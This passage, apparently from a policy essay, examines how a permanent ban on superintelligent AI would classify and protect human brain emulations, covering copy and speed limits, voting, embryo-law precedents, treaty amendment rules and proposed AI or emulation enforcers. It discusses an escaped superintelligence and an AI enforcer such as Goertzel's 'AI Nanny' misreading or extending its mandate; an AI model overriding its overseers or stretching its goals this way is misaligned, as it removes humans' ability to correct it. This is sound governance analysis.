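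| It runs at human speed, unless it agrees to run slower | Outpacing its supervisors, or losing touch with its friends | Inspectors who count simulation steps | The chance to think faster |
| Only one copy runs at a time | Mass-produced workers, soldiers and voters | Inspectors with a tamper-resistant log | The chance to multiply, and privacy about when they are awake |
| Engineers edit it only for medical reasons | Forced loyalty and gradual enhancement | An independent doctor | Much of the control over their own mind |
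| It does no AI research and can't change its own software | Building forbidden AI, or rewriting itself | Inspectors who monitor its work computers | For some people, a career |

The speed rule has to set a minimum as well as a maximum. Without a minimum, an operator could punish an emulation by running it at a hundredth of human speed, and a friend's hour-long visit would then feel like 36 seconds to the emulation.

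The rule on deletion depends on good backups. Sandberg told Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* that death is usually bad partly because it is irreversible, whereas an emulation restored from a backup loses only its memories since the last save. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that developers of today's most advanced AIs might spend about 0.1% of their running costs on storing them. For an unmodified emulation, which costs $770 million to $1.1 billion a year to run, that would be $770,000 to $1.1 million. At $20 per terabyte, a full saved state costs $70,000 to $100,000 to store, so this budget would cover about eleven a year. An accident would then erase a month or so of the person's memories.

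Sandberg also recommends strict privacy for emulations and legal protection or ownership of their hardware, which is in a sense their body. *Sims and Vulnerability* (Chomanski 2022) quotes this proposal along with Sandberg's suggestion of encryption and tamper-resistant machines. Ownership would stop an operator's creditors from selling the machine while an emulation was running on it. But it conflicts with the limits, because an owner who can alter the machine can speed it up. Sealed hardware that neither the emulation nor the operator can alter alone would solve both problems.

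Bostrom and Shulman suggest letting an earlier saved state of a mind approve or veto an edit after seeing its effects. Engineers would save the patient, make the edit and let her live with it for a week. They would then pause her, start the saved version and show it how the week had gone. This might catch an edit that made her obedient, which she would probably welcome once edited. The two versions never run at once, so the procedure respects the copy limit. But only one version can continue afterwards, and a week of somebody's life is lost with the other, so a year-long trial would be much harder to justify.

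The research rule restricts emulations less than it seems, because the ban would already stop everyone from building dangerous AI. The rule adds only that an emulation must stay away from its own software, which would be a real loss to an emulated neuroscientist but not to an emulated violinist.

### Counting votes when voters can be copied

Bostrom and Shulman argue that once somebody can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, society must either change one-person-one-vote or regulate the making of such minds. They say the same about a universal basic income, which would run out of money if anyone could create new claimants overnight. Both arguments concern digital minds in general, but they apply fully to emulations. The copy limit regulates the making of emulations, so a lawful emulation could keep one vote.

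Unlawful copies are the difficult case. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that the law might limit the political power of copies made by illegal mass replication, so that nobody gains by making them. This would probably work, but it would penalise the copies for what their maker did.

A gentler scheme would have the copies share the original's vote at first, then give each one a full vote after eighteen years of separate life, the age at which most people gain the vote. If running an emulation costs $770 million a year, a dishonest operator would pay about $14 billion for each extra vote. If that fell to $23,000 a year, each vote would cost about $414,000, still an expensive way to buy an election.

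Sandberg, who calls this kind of fraud "ballot box stuffing", also asks whether copies start with equal shares of what the original owned, and whether an inactive backup gets a share. Equal shares seem reasonable for running copies, but a backup doesn't need one until somebody starts it.

### The iBlastoid decision

Drafters must also define what belongs in the category. Australia's embryo regulator has already had to classify a laboratory creation that didn't exist when parliament wrote the law. In 2020 Monash University's Polo Laboratory reprogrammed adult skin cells into "iBlastoids", which closely resemble human embryos less than about a week old. The laboratory contacted the regulator, a licensing committee of the National Health and Medical Research Council (NHMRC), and agreed to stop making them until the committee ruled.

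The committee decided in October 2020 that iBlastoids were human embryos under the law, and announced this in March 2021, when the research came out. NHMRC's *Regulation of research involving human embryos and embryo-like structures in Australia* (2023) explains that the law's definition covers more than fertilised eggs. It also includes an entity with a human genome created by "any other process that initiates organised development", if the entity has the potential to reach the stage at which the primitive streak appears, around day 15, when an embryo starts to form its main layers of tissue. An iBlastoid needs no egg or sperm, but the committee found that it met this second part of the definition.

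*Meet the iBlastoid*, an article in Monash University's Monash Lens, said that an iBlastoid is made from skin cells and is not an embryo, since only sperm and egg can make a real one. The university was classifying the iBlastoid by its origin rather than, as the committee did, by what it could become.

The decision delayed the research but didn't end it. Monash made no iBlastoids from July 2020 until it received a licence in October 2022. NHMRC's *Licence 309729* (2024) allows Monash to use up to 117,010 iBlastoids, provided it tracks each one, keeps them at named sites and uses cells only from staff and students who have consented. By 28 February 2026 Monash had made 37,017, according to NHMRC (2026).

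The committee has since judged other embryo models by their features. In 2023 it found that one type of gastruloid, a model of a slightly later stage, was not an embryo because it lacked some of the cells that form tissues such as the placenta. For models that develop in an unusual order, NHMRC now applies the 14-day limit on embryo research by stage of development instead of by number of days. Each ruling covers one model and is based on the science at the time, so the committee can decide differently later.

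Whether an embryo model legally counts as an embryo may depend on the country. *Human Stem Cell-Based Embryo Models in Implantation Research* finds it plausible that the Australian and Dutch definitions cover some models, but unclear whether the British one does, because it circularly defines an embryo as "a live human embryo". A global ban would need a single definition of an emulation, because otherwise operators would move to the country whose definition suited them best.

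A drafter could copy the Australian approach of wording the law broadly and letting a standing expert committee apply it case by case. The analogy fails in other ways:

- The committee ignored how Monash made the iBlastoids, but the law still requires human cells with a human genome. An emulation has no cells, and what it is made of is the main thing people dispute.
- Nobody trains a ball of cells to pass as an embryo. People could train an AI to pass as a person, so a definition of emulation has to look at the scan and the program's inner workings as well as its behaviour.
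- Embryo status restricts what scientists may do, but it doesn't give the embryo a future. Monash must stop each iBlastoid's development by day 14, and the committee considers it particularly important that there is no prospect of sentience. An emulation would need its status because it might be sentient already.
- A pause of 27 months cost the laboratory time. A running emulation that had to wait that long for a ruling would lose more than two years with its friends and family.

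### Safety measures that mistreat a mind

Bradley and Saad argue that making a mind safe can easily mean mistreating it. They list ten wrongs its makers might commit: wrongful creation, destruction, suffering, deception, brainwashing, surveillance, exploitation, confinement, stunting and disenfranchisement. Their example is Emma, the composite emulation whose makers train her until she wants what they want.

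Much of this doesn't apply to an emulation of one person, because her values come from the scan rather than from training. The proposed rules also forbid deletion, forced work and most edits, and they let her vote. But they still involve surveillance and confinement, and perhaps stunting.

The charge of stunting seems the weakest. Bradley and Saad are concerned with developers who suppress a mind's abilities, whereas a limit of human speed leaves the emulation with the abilities everyone else has. The limit would become unfair if the law let biological people enhance their minds but forbade emulations to do the same.

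Confinement is a more serious problem. Bradley and Saad point out that imprisoning an innocent person is wrong however much freedom she has inside the prison. For now, an emulation can't go far because few buildings could hold the hardware she needs. If that hardware shrank to the size of a suitcase, keeping her in a licensed data centre would be a choice, and the enforcer would need a better reason than convenience. The enforcer could at least let her move between licensed sites.

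The surveillance is easier to defend if inspectors record what the operator does to the emulation without monitoring her thoughts. She would need a log of every start, stop and copy as evidence if she ever took the operator to court.

Benefits can make an emulation's life worth living without excusing the wrongs in it, so an operator couldn't justify all this by giving the emulation a long and pleasant life. Bradley and Saad use an example from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who observes that he couldn't justify punching a colleague by pointing out that he had once supported her pay rise.

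Their argument is most convincing for the failed attempts before a working emulation. These may be confused or in pain, and Sandberg thinks people would have a duty to care for them. He is unsure whether researchers could store a damaged emulation while they tried to make a better one. Storage seems the least bad option when an emulation is suffering and nobody can help it yet, provided the laboratory has to restart it once a repair exists. Storing a hundred failed attempts would cost $7 million to $10 million, far less than running one emulation for a year. A laboratory might object that a program so badly broken isn't anybody, but Bradley and Saad think even a 1% chance that Emma has interests like a human's would require her makers to justify how they treat her.

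They also suggest a tax that would rise with the signs of moral status a system shows and with how badly its owner treats it. That might suit borderline AI systems, but it would let owners of emulations pay to commit abuse that the law ought to forbid.

### A permanent lower class

A separate category could turn into a caste. Bostrom and Shulman worry about this for all digital minds, and propose two principles to prevent it. Two beings with the same functions and the same conscious experience should not differ in moral status because of what they run on, or because of how they came into existence. However, Bostrom and Shulman accept that beings of equal status may need different rules, for example on reproduction, because digital minds are much easier to copy.

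Drafters could tell a fair rule from a caste rule by asking whether the rule takes away something that other people have. Nobody else can think at five times human speed or be in two places at once, so the limits on speed and copies leave an emulation equal to its neighbours. But other people can move house, and they can take a job without an inspector watching their computer. Rules that restrict these freedoms need a stronger justification and should lapse unless renewed.

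Emulations may also deserve compensation for the restrictions placed on them. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that misaligned AIs might be owed compensation for restrictions that protect the public, especially once strict safety measures are no longer needed. A harmless emulation who had put up with the same restrictions would have a stronger claim than a misaligned AI.

*Comment on “Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society”* criticises some of Bostrom and Shulman's points as too conservative and too anthropomorphic. It argues that they seem to be adapting the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, whose basic categories won't survive an intelligence explosion. This objection may be fair for digital minds in general, but it is much weaker here, because a ban is meant to prevent the explosion and an unmodified emulation has a human mind.

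### Abuse on hidden servers

People who might want to be emulated already fear that their minds could run on a system controlled by someone who doesn't have their interests at heart. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), a survey of people who work on preserving the dead for possible revival, mentions this worry and adds that it might be more frightening if you believe the emulation would be you.

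Bostrom and Shulman point out that somebody could create, imprison, mistreat or murder a digital mind inside a computer without anyone outside seeing it. They want something like child protection services for digital minds, with the power to monitor privately owned machines. To protect privacy, they suggest a digital inspector with full access that reports any crime and forgets the rest. Under a ban, the inspector would be illegal if it were an advanced AI, and if it were an emulation, forgetting each inspection would erase part of a person's life. A simple program that checked the computer's log would avoid both problems but be less thorough.

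Chomanski, who writes specifically about emulations, doubts that official protectors would do much good. He cites studies that found no effect of mandatory reporting and child protection investigations on children's wellbeing, and he expects people with money at stake to gain control of any licensing body. He would rather have protection agencies compete for emulations as customers, so that an emulation could leave a bad agency. He also suggests letting emulations choose their citizenship.

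Competition would help only if emulations could pay. An emulation that earned $200 an hour would cover about 0.2% of its running costs of at least $88,000 an hour, so for a long time it would depend on whoever owned the chips. The law could require operators to put enough money in trust before they scan anyone to pay for an advocate and permanent storage if the operator went bankrupt. Chomanski would also let outsiders sue on behalf of emulated animals, which can't hire anybody, and keep part of the damages. This might be more useful than competition, because a human emulation that couldn't reach a lawyer would need the same help.

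Current hardware gives emulations some protection against secret abuse. Running one at human speed requires moving about 11,000 terabytes of data a second. If a thief ran a stolen emulation from a rack of drives that can move one terabyte a second, each second of experience would take about three hours, and the victim would experience less than an hour a year. Anything faster needs a large cluster, which inspectors are already looking for. This protection will weaken as computers improve.

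Banning emulations outright wouldn't solve the problem, and Chomanski warns that it could encourage a black market run by unscrupulous people. It would also leave victims with nobody to turn to, since an emulation on a hidden server would have little reason to call for help if its rescuers had to delete it.

### Does consent bind later copies?

One reply to all these objections is that the person consented. Bradley and Saad show that this reply fails for Emma, because her makers would have to shape her mind before she could agree to anything. But a person who volunteers to be scanned can read the rules, ask questions and refuse. She can also choose an advocate in advance and decide what should happen if the emulation wakes up damaged. Chomanski notes that if the emulation is the same person as the original, she could hire her own protection agency before the scan.

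An emulation of someone who agreed to be scanned would probably still consent at first. One respondent to the biostasis survey observed that a faithful emulation of somebody enthusiastic about emulation would stay enthusiastic. But the emulation might change its mind after a year in a data centre, and the earlier signature shouldn't bind it. If it is the same person, it should be able to withdraw, as patients can withdraw from a medical trial. If it is a new person, it never consented. Either way, consent given before scanning can justify making the emulation, but not everything that anyone later does to it. An emulation that withdrew couldn't go back to its old body, so the law would have to offer it another operator, or suspension or deletion if it freely chose either.

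Copying makes a separate legal category for emulations harder to design. Sandberg asks whether a contract applies to both copies when a signatory is copied. For financial obligations it reasonably could, because the two copies can split a debt. Bostrom and Shulman think closely related copies might share some rights and responsibilities, as a person today is responsible for what they did years ago.

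Agreeing to be harmed is different. Sandberg considers an emulation who volunteers for a painful and lethal experiment, knowing that the copy who suffers will be deleted and replaced from a backup. She may sincerely accept this before she is copied. Afterwards, one copy wakes up in the laboratory and learns that she is the one who will die. She remembers agreeing, but she now stands to lose everything for someone else's benefit.

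Bostrom and Shulman warn that informed consent can't reliably protect digital minds, partly because one unusually compliant individual could be copied into an enormous exploited underclass. The copy limit would prevent that. If the law ever allowed an exception for experiments, each copy should be free to refuse to take part after waking, and the laboratory should have to support any that did. If 1% of a thousand copies refused, the laboratory would have to support ten new people, at a cost of at least $7.7 billion a year.

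## What if a permanent enforcer classifies emulations wrongly?

Good rules for emulations don't protect them if the enforcer classifies them as something else. The enforcer could make this mistake on the first day of the ban, or it could classify emulations correctly at first and start getting it wrong decades later, even if the wording of the rules never changes.

### How a definition changes while its words stay the same

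British courts reversed their interpretation of the country's embryo law in about two months. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 defined an embryo as "a live human embryo where fertilisation is complete". Scientists later developed cell nuclear replacement, a cloning method that puts the nucleus of a body cell into an unfertilised egg, without fertilisation. Bruno Quintavalle, a campaigner for the Pro-Life Alliance, argued that the Act therefore didn't cover cloned embryos. The High Court agreed in *Regina (on the Application of Bruno Quintavalle on Behalf of Pro-Life Alliance)* in November 2001. The Court of Appeal overturned that decision in January 2002, and the House of Lords upheld the Court of Appeal's ruling in *Regina v Secretary of State for Health ex parte Quintavalle* (2003).

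Lord Steyn, one of the judges, explained that courts generally treat an Act as "always speaking", so they can apply its words to present-day conditions. Progress Educational Trust's *Interpreting the House of Lords decision on cloning* calls the decision an important precedent for cases where science has overtaken the law. The outcome was probably good, since the alternative was to leave cloned embryos outside the Act, but senior judges had read the same eight words in opposite ways.

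An AI ban could drift like this in either direction. MIRI's drafts define AI as a computational system that does tasks requiring cognition, and today every such system is a product. If surgeons learned to replace damaged brain tissue with chips, nobody would call a stroke patient an AI because 1% of her brain was artificial. But if a later patient had 60% of his brain replaced, a computational system would do most of his thinking, and the definition would begin to fit him. It would fit the first emulation completely, even though that emulation would be a person.

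An exemption for "human minds" could cause the opposite drift. If each approved edit became a precedent for the next, the woman whose edits began with a cure for epilepsy could eventually hold a million things in mind and still count as human. The exemption would then cover the kind of mind the drafters wanted to prevent.

Even a number can drift. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, points out that a limit on computing doesn't stop progress, because developers find better data and algorithms. Suppose a research ban slows this so much that efficiency doubles only every five years. After fifty years, a training run at the limit of 10^24 FLOP would achieve what now takes

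2^10 × 10^24 ≈ 10^27 FLOP

The limit would be a thousand times looser, even though nobody had changed it. A test that compares machines with humans, like the one in Sanders and Casar's summary, would also loosen if medicine made humans smarter.

### Mechanism, capability or purpose

Drafters can define forbidden AI by how it works, what it can do or what danger they want to prevent. A definition based on how AI works is usually the easiest to check, but it goes out of date when somebody builds a mind in a new way. Scher and colleagues, who call artificial superintelligence "a moving target", reduce this problem by defining AI broadly, but their definition treats an unmodified emulation and a heavily edited one alike.

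A capability test distinguishes an emulation of an ordinary adult from an edited emulation. MIRI defines ASI as an AI with such superhuman abilities that it could destroy humanity. This definition excludes the ordinary emulation and eventually covers the edited one. Finke thinks capability limits might never need relaxing, because they would measure the danger directly. However, nobody has yet defined capability levels that hold up against people trying to cheat.

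Capability tests can also come to cover more over time, because technology keeps making it possible for people to do more damage with less intelligence. A ban on any program able to cause a global catastrophe, for example, would start to cover ordinary emulations if a future kit for engineering viruses let an ordinary adult cause one. The word "superhuman" in MIRI's definition guards against this, so drafters should keep it.

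Under a purpose test, the enforcer asks whether a case resembles what the drafters feared. In the preamble to Scher and colleagues' agreement, the stated fear is that superintelligence would lead to "the deaths of all people". An emulation of one ordinary adult poses no such threat, while a mind whose thinking no human can follow might. But officials can describe a purpose narrowly or broadly. If they took the purpose to be Aguirre's aim of stopping people from building machines that replace humans, they could forbid even a harmless emulation that took somebody's job.

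| Test | Unmodified emulation | Edited to hold a million things in mind | What could change the answers without an amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanism: any computational system that thinks | Forbidden | Forbidden | A ruling that the word "system" excludes persons |
| Mechanism: machine learning only | Allowed | Allowed | A ruling that a brain's own learning counts |
| Capability: superhuman and able to destroy humanity | Allowed | Forbidden at some point | Smarter humans, who would raise the bar for "superhuman" |
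| Purpose: preventing human extinction | Allowed | Probably forbidden | New officials who describe the purpose differently |

The purpose test gives the best answers for both emulations, but it also depends most on who applies it.

### A treaty body

Human officials can notice that a definition has gone wrong, and both of MIRI's drafts let them change it. How hard the definition would be to change depends partly on how they label the change.

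Article III of the treaty on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website lets the technical staff propose new technical definitions. The Executive Council votes on a proposal if it can't reach a consensus within 24 hours. Ten of its 15 members make a quorum, so six votes could be enough. But Article XIV requires an amendment for any fundamental revision, and a single country can block an amendment. The definition of AI is in Article II, which the treaty doesn't include in its examples of articles where staff may change definitions. A decision that emulations aren't AI might therefore need six votes or the consent of every country in the treaty.

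Scher and colleagues give the United States and China a veto over both kinds of change. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes the two countries as the council's initial and "perhaps" ultimate members. Either government could keep a mistaken classification in force indefinitely or block a mistaken new one.

Both versions let the Director-General immediately change the computing limits, the size of regulated clusters or the boundaries of restricted research if waiting would pose a security risk. The change expires after thirty days unless the council approves it. Neither version includes a similar emergency power to halt a deletion while someone checks whether the program is a person.

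Article VIII of the earlier draft is more flexible about research. A division of the enforcer may redefine restricted research when conditions change or when a researcher asks. A laboratory could therefore request a ruling on brain scanning, but an emulation has no right to request one about itself. Article XIII lets the enforcer test AI models and use the results to decide whether the limits need revising. Such tests might help an emulation's case by showing that it has only ordinary abilities, but they assess danger and wouldn't settle whether it is a person.

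A Director-General may serve at most eight years, so a century would need at least 13 of them. This turnover makes mistakes easier to correct, because a new Director-General hasn't staked their reputation on the old ruling. It also makes drift more likely, because most Directors-General will never have met anyone who drafted the ban.

### An AI enforcer

An AI enforcer wouldn't need successors. In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed a machine somewhat smarter than humans, with worldwide surveillance and a large force of robots. It would prevent a Singularity, a runaway growth in machine intelligence, until people knew how to make one go well. It would have a fixed list of goals, a strong inhibition against changing them, and a requirement to hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. His later paper, *Should Humanity Build a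 Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), also considers a Nanny that would prevent the Singularity "eternally", which is closer to a permanent ban.

The Nanny would itself be the kind of AI the ban forbids, so drafters would have to exempt it. It might also be too hard to build safely. LessWrong's *Nanny AI* reports an argument by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon that a safe Nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of making a friendly superintelligence.

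Even a Nanny that worked as designed could misclassify emulations, because several of its goals depend on the word "human". It must help abolish involuntary human death, avoid actions that a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew about them in advance, and be open to suggestions from "intelligent, thoughtful humans" that it has misread its goals.

If the Nanny counts only biological humans as human, it would not treat deleting an emulation as a human death. It would also have no duty to consider complaints from emulations, the people best placed to point out the error. Biological humans could still object on an emulation's behalf, but its survival would depend on how many of them cared.

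If the Nanny counts emulations as human, it might extend its mandate in a way nobody intended. About 60 million people die each year, most of them against their will. An enforcer with orders to abolish involuntary death might scan all of them and fill the world with the kind of hardware a ban is meant to limit.

Goertzel admits that the Nanny could misinterpret even the instruction to be open-minded. His entire answer to the possibility that somebody finds a fatal flaw after it is switched on is "Oops." He is also relaxed about delay. If people learned how to build a friendly superintelligence after 20 years, they would have to wait another 180, but he expects them to be alive and comfortable in the meantime. An emulation that the Nanny did not recognise might not be alive or comfortable during that wait.

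An AI could keep the exact original wording without keeping the original meaning. Many neuroscientists describe the brain as a computational system. An AI enforcer that agreed with them could conclude that Article II covers every human being, and that a schoolchild's learning breaks the training limit in about six weeks. Any human official would see that this is absurd, and an AI might too, but its makers would have to be sure of that before they gave it control.

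### Asking the founders

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and lock-in* (2022) that advanced AI could keep an institution's goals stable for far longer than human organisations can. They think AI could preserve even nuanced goals perfectly, and that institutions run by AI could pursue them for millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

The storage part of this is easy to believe. Suppose an enforcer keeps its definitions at five sites, compares them every year and replaces any copy that differs from the majority. If each copy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of corruption in a year, the chance that three or more fail together is about

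10 × 0.001^3 = 1 in 100 million

Over a million years, that adds up to about 1%. Two more copies would reduce it to roughly 1 in 29,000.

A perfect copy of the text doesn't settle how to treat something its drafters never imagined. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that the institution could store emulations of its founders and consult them on unclear cases. This is a good solution for most questions, because a founder can explain what she meant. It would also resolve the schoolchild's case immediately.

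Asking emulations of the founders whether emulations are allowed is circular, because the enforcer would have to permit emulations before it could ask. If the founders said no, they would be declaring their own advice to be the output of a forbidden AI, and if they said yes, they would be judging their own case. The enforcer would also have to start a mind to ask it, then suspend or delete it, when the lawfulness of doing so might be part of the question.

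The founders might not be available in time either. A drafter aged 50 in 2027 would be 72 on Schons's optimistic date for a human emulation, but 148 on the neuroscientists' median date. Nobody could consult her then unless somebody had preserved her brain. Even if they could, starting her from the same saved state each time would preserve her values but leave her unaware of everything that had happened since. She would need a briefing, and whoever wrote it would have a great deal of influence over her answer.

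Asking the drafters now would be much simpler. They could write down whether they mean to forbid copies of people, and why. Their successors would still have to interpret the answer, but wouldn't need to emulate a drafter to get it.

### An enforcer staffed by emulations

Emulations could also enforce the ban. Shulman's identical copies, regularly reset by their operator to one saved state, would have human common sense and wouldn't drift as generations of officials do. Goertzel suspects that an AI built by closely copying the brain would be harder to turn into a Nanny, because its designers would understand it less well. That weaker understanding is a drawback in such a powerful enforcer. But an enforcer who knows what a person is may classify emulations better than a machine with a fixed list of goals.

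The drawback of identical copies is that they make identical mistakes. Suppose a panel of three judges decides whether a program is a person, and each judge is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong with probability

3 × 0.1^2 × 0.9 + 0.1^3 = 2.8%

Three copies of one judge, given the same evidence, would be wrong together about 10% of the time. A thousand copies would be wrong together just as often, so an appeal from one copy to another would not correct their errors.

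Emulated officials would have a stake in how emulations are classified. They might recognise other emulations too readily out of sympathy, or refuse to recognise them to remain the only ones. Excluding emulations from the decision wouldn't make it impartial, since humans may not want the competition. A panel with both would at least have members biased in different directions.

Emulated enforcers would be difficult to remove. If a government dismissed a thousand emulated inspectors, it would have to keep paying for their computers or suspend them, a choice it doesn't face with human inspectors. It would depend on those same inspectors to carry out the order, because they would be its police force. The ban would also have to let the inspectors be copied many times while forbidding such copying for everyone else, which would create the sort of concentrated power that makes copying dangerous.

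### Which mistakes can be undone

Some wrong classifications do far more lasting harm than others.

| Mistake | Could a later enforcer undo it? | What people lose anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing to permit emulation | Yes, by permitting it | The chance of emulation for anyone who died without a preserved brain |
| Suspending a harmless emulation | Yes, as long as the saved file survives | Years with friends and family |
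| Deleting a harmless emulation | No | A person's life |
| Permitting a dangerous emulation that its operator can still switch off | Yes, by suspending it | Whatever damage it has done so far |
| Permitting a program that becomes an escaped superintelligence | No | Possibly everything |

An unsure enforcer should therefore prefer mistakes it could correct later. It can avoid both irreversible errors by refusing new emulations and suspending existing ones.

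But a mistake is reversible only if somebody is able and willing to reverse it. If an AI enforcer can't revise its decisions and nobody can overrule it, a suspended emulation is never restarted, and a refused technology is never developed. The first two mistakes in the table then become permanent as well. Caution does much less harm when people can correct the enforcer, so drafters choosing the rule for emulations must consider who will apply it.

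### Does every repair weaken the ban?

Finke surveyed treaties on weapons and the environment and found none that specifies conditions under which the whole treaty ends. Finke recommends that an AI agreement run for five years while a new organisation works out when development could safely resume. If the countries can't agree on the organisation's conditions by then, they may extend the agreement by two years or end it.

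This would be a poor model for a permanent ban, because a dispute over emulations could also end the ban on superintelligence. Finke also warns that an expiry date gives lobbyists a target and lets developers prepare to restart. Putting an expiry date only on the classification of emulations would avoid most of these problems. If the classification expired, the enforcer would have to decide again how to classify emulations, but nobody could build a superintelligence in the meantime.

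Appeals would work faster than reviews. Under Article XI of MIRI's drafts, a country must answer a complaint within five days, but only another country can make one. An emulation would need a government to take up its case. A suspended emulation couldn't ask one to, so someone independent would need the power to appeal on its behalf.

A government that lost the appeal couldn't rescue the emulation by withdrawing from the treaty. It would have to give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable all its large chip clusters, including the one the emulation runs on. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which Finke cites, also lets a country leave over a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the countries didn't foresee the change and it radically transforms their obligations. The arrival of emulations would probably meet neither condition, since people have written about them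 for decades and inspecting one more kind of program would add little to a country's obligations.

Supporters of a strict ban can reply that any way of amending it could also be used to weaken it. Scher and colleagues describe hard-to-amend treaties as "thus hard-to-weaken". They point out that countries have never amended the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and instead adapt it through conferences every five years. Finke expects companies to put substantial effort into meeting any condition for relaxing an agreement, whatever its purpose. If personhood were such a condition, the owner of a half-finished superhuman emulation would surely claim that it was a person.

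A rough calculation gives the reply some support. MIRI's drafts require a review every three years, or 33 in a century. Suppose each review has a 5% chance of correcting a mistaken classification and a 1% chance of wrongly exempting something dangerous. Suppose too that the enforcer could require confirmation of any change from a second body, which would approve 80% of the good changes and 10% of the bad ones.

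| Outcome within a century | One body decides | A second body must confirm |
|---|---|---|
| The enforcer corrects the mistake | 82% | 74% |
| The enforcer exempts something dangerous | 28% | 3% |

These percentages are invented, and even 3% is a lot if the danger is a superintelligence. But they show that a ban can be made correctable without becoming equally easy to weaken. The second body blocks most bad changes and few good ones, provided it doesn't share the first body's biases or answer to the same governments.

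Refusing all amendments wouldn't keep the ban strong either. The computing limit in the earlier example became, in effect, a thousand times looser because nobody changed it. An enforcer has to be able to tighten such limits, and drafters could make tightening easier than loosening.

Making the ban easier to tighten would endanger emulations, though, because an official could broaden the definition of AI until it covered them. Drafters could prevent the worst result by separating the power to stop a program from the power to destroy it. An amendment that replaced deletion with suspension would not let anyone run anything new, so the only extra security work would be guarding the saved file.
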